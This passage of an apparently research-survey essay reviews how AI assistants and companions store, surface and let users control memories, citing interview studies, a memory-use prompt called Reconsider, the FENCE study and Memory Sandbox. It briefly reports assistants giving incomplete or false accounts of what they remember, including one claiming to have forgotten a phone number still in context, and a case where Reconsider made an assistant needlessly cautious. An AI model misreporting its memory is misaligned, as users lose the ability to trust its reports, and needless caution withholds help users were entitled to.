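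People who use AI companions may want memories to be mentioned less explicitly in conversation. *Before Bringing It Up* interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, and its findings about memory come from eight of them, who mostly used Chinese services such as Xingye and Doubao. One liked it when a companion asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried yet. Another liked a scene in which a character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating an old gesture. They valued the continuity more than an announcement that the companion remembered.

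They often complained about accurate memories brought up at the wrong time. A companion asked one woman if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. When another user wanted an iced drink to cool down, the companion reminded the user not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user said. One person didn't want a passing mood remembered at all, but said "one week is enough" if it had to be.

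These preferences make it harder to show users what a companion remembers. A user may like it when a companion repeats a familiar gesture without comment, but can't tell whether it used a stored memory or made a lucky guess. One solution could be to show the source in a separate display beneath the reply, as ChatGPT's Sources does. The user could then check where a remark came from without the companion interrupting a scene to explain. The interviewers didn't test this design.

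Reconsider is a written procedure for deciding how to use a memory. The model is meant to check whether each item is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model should then ignore the item, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first. Because a question can itself be an unwelcome reminder, it must be easy to decline and must not reveal the stored detail.

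Nobody has tested Reconsider with users. Two AI judges compared replies that five models wrote using Reconsider with replies they wrote using a short set of basic instructions, across 80 invented scenarios. One judge preferred Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and the basic instructions in 21.3%. For the other judge, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. In a smaller test on two of the models, the researchers compared Reconsider with a prompt that gave the same general conversational advice but had no rules about memory. Reconsider's lead fell to between 5 and 8 percentage points, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the general advice.

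In one scenario, Reconsider made the assistant too cautious. A user who couldn't sleep mentioned "that thing", and the assistant knew of two recent worries, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With the basic instructions, it asked about both, but with Reconsider it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to name the problem, even though the procedure allowed it to suggest the two worries.

Reconsider is also only a set of instructions. The software still places every stored detail in the context window, including the ones the model should ignore. A company that promises its product won't use a memory would need to have the software remove it from the context window before the model writes the reply.

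### When the user asks what it remembers

Many people try to manage an assistant's memory by talking to the assistant. In the conventional half of the FENCE study, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories without help. Seven told the assistant to forget the information or stop keeping it, and two deleted the conversation. For most users, the assistant's response to such requests may therefore matter more than the layout of its settings page.

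One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, and it confirmed that it had. "Let me test it," the participant said, and asked for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible earlier in the same chat. "I don't believe it," the participant said. The doubt was reasonable, because the model probably still had the number in its context window. Its answer showed only that it was going along with the request, so the user couldn't tell from it whether the number was still in stored memory.

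Jarin and colleagues tested commercial assistants with invented users and found that the assistants' accounts of their own memory were incomplete and sometimes wrong. A model could leave out stored facts because it can report only the information the software gives it. If the product stores 200 details and retrieves ten, an accurate description of those ten can still mislead the user about the other 190.

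Instructions to be truthful therefore need support from the software. When someone asks what the assistant remembers, the product could show everything in the memory store, with the model adding only an explanation. When someone asks the assistant to forget something, the product could report which memory it deleted and which copies remain, such as the transcript. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that the system, not the model, produce the record of what the system did, since a model's explanation can be plausible but inaccurate. If the product can't produce a complete list, the assistant should tell the user and link to the page with the memory controls.

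Without such a record, people invent their own tests. Another participant in the FENCE study proposed opening a new chat and asking about two old conversations, one protected and one ordinary. If the assistant could recall only the ordinary one, the participant would conclude that the protected one had stayed out of memory. Comparing two conversations is better than asking about one, but it isn't proof, because the software may have kept the protected one and failed to retrieve it.

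### Looking through memory later

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), an early design for reviewing memory, gave users more control than most current products do. It showed each piece of a conversation as an object on the screen. Users could add, edit, delete, reorder or hide these objects, drag them into another conversation to share them, and ask the model to combine several into a summary. The original text stayed available behind each summary.

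The user was meant to see exactly the conversation that the model would receive. If an old instruction was causing trouble, the user could hide it and try again. A hidden object turned grey but stayed on the screen, so the user could tell that it still existed. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" has a similar purpose, but when the subject drops out of the conversation, nothing shows the user that the sources remain.

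Memory Sandbox was a research prototype that ran on GPT-3.5 and handled separate conversations. Its method would be hard to apply to years of chats. Huang and colleagues thought users had a poor mental model of what chatbots remember, but they left user studies to future work and didn't test whether their design improved that model.

Kim and colleagues found that few later tools had adopted these ideas. Of the tools they compared, only Memory Sandbox and one other research prototype let users hide a memory without deleting it, and only ChatGPT's saved memory had a built-in way to restore an earlier version. They argue that people who can't undo a deletion become reluctant to delete anything, so the store fills with old entries. This is plausible, but they did not study the people using the tools.

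They also suggest that designers have relied too heavily on a few comparisons, chiefly with databases and human memory. The database comparison encourages designers to accumulate records, while the human one can hide the fact that software may keep something indefinitely. They explore alternatives including personal diaries, community archives and version control, which programmers use to record every change to a file so they can undo it. With version control, the woman whose synthesised memory suddenly describes her as anxious about money could look up when the phrase appeared and what it replaced, then restore the earlier wording.

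### The case for showing less

Showing people their profiles can upset them. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, said that when Bing first introduced memory, the team initially planned to let users see and edit their profiles (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team quickly found that people were "ridiculously sensitive" about entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and "had to hide" the profiles.

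The remark is a short recollection that leaves out how many people complained and whether Bing kept using the profiles. Still, it suggests that findings about simpler displays may not apply to profiles like these. Google's My Activity page left people less worried on balance, but it listed their searches and videos, not judgments about their character.

Hiding the profile helps the company more than the user. If the description is wrong, it may keep affecting replies, and the user can't see it to correct it. One of the companion users was sometimes outgoing but had been treated as introverted in every situation, and reported that explicit corrections could help. If the description is accurate but hurtful, it is still unclear why an assistant needs it. A company that would be embarrassed to show users an entry has a good reason not to store it. A note that someone prefers direct feedback,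 for example, would be useful for many tasks and easy to show them.

A more general objection is that people stop reading notices they see all the time. Short experiments are poorly suited to testing this because the notices are still new to participants. The students used the privacy panel in one session, and the FENCE sessions lasted about an hour. A panel that appears whenever a message contains a name would soon become tiresome, because ordinary emails are full of names. If an assistant announced every routine memory, people could also miss the notice that it had saved something about their health.

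### Keeping less by default

If people won't read every notice, a product can reduce how much they need to check. Shape of AI, an online library of interface patterns, distinguishes memory that applies everywhere, memory confined to one project or conversation, and memory that lasts only for the current session. Memory that applies everywhere is convenient for lasting preferences such as tone or language, but it can bring details into conversations where they don't belong. Confining memory to one project or conversation prevents this but is less convenient.

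Project-only memory fits the way people already separate parts of their lives. A user who keeps job applications in one project and a novel in another can predict fairly well where each will come up, without reading a list of memories. But the limit applies only to what the assistant can use in its replies. The company still has the transcripts, so a user would be mistaken to think that a project keeps its contents from the company.

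Automatic deletion suits information that goes out of date. The companion users complained about reminders of colds and moods that had long passed. FENCE's automatic deletion covers the visible chat as well as the memory. Most of the smart speaker owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey said they would probably use automatic deletion. The right period is hard to choose because a week is plenty for a cold, but a nut allergy may last for life.

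Keeping memory off until the user turns it on gives the clearest evidence of consent, but some people who would benefit will never find the switch. A compromise is to leave memory on but exclude certain subjects, as Claude does by default with sensitive topics. Xu and colleagues point out that the subjects Anthropic names cover only some of their 15 categories. Anthropic's list omits emotional vulnerability, negative self-image and career troubles, and any company can change its list later. In FENCE, the user chooses the list from categories the researchers wrote.

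Xu and colleagues defend strict defaults by arguing that a user can add something useful the assistant didn't save, but an unwanted memory is harder to undo. This is convincing for a break-up or a job search, but less so for an allergy, because the user may not discover that the assistant didn't save it until a recipe contains nuts. They acknowledge that someone who generally wants health information forgotten may still want an allergy remembered.

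On the evidence so far, strict defaults seem better than constant notices for most sensitive subjects, because they protect people who never open the settings. No study has compared the two directly or measured which better helps people predict what the assistant will keep. People also need to be able to see a default when it affects them. If someone mentions a nut allergy while asking for a cake recipe, the assistant could answer, then ask once whether to remember the allergy for future recipes. If the person declines or ignores the question, it should save nothing and tell them they will need to mention the allergy again.
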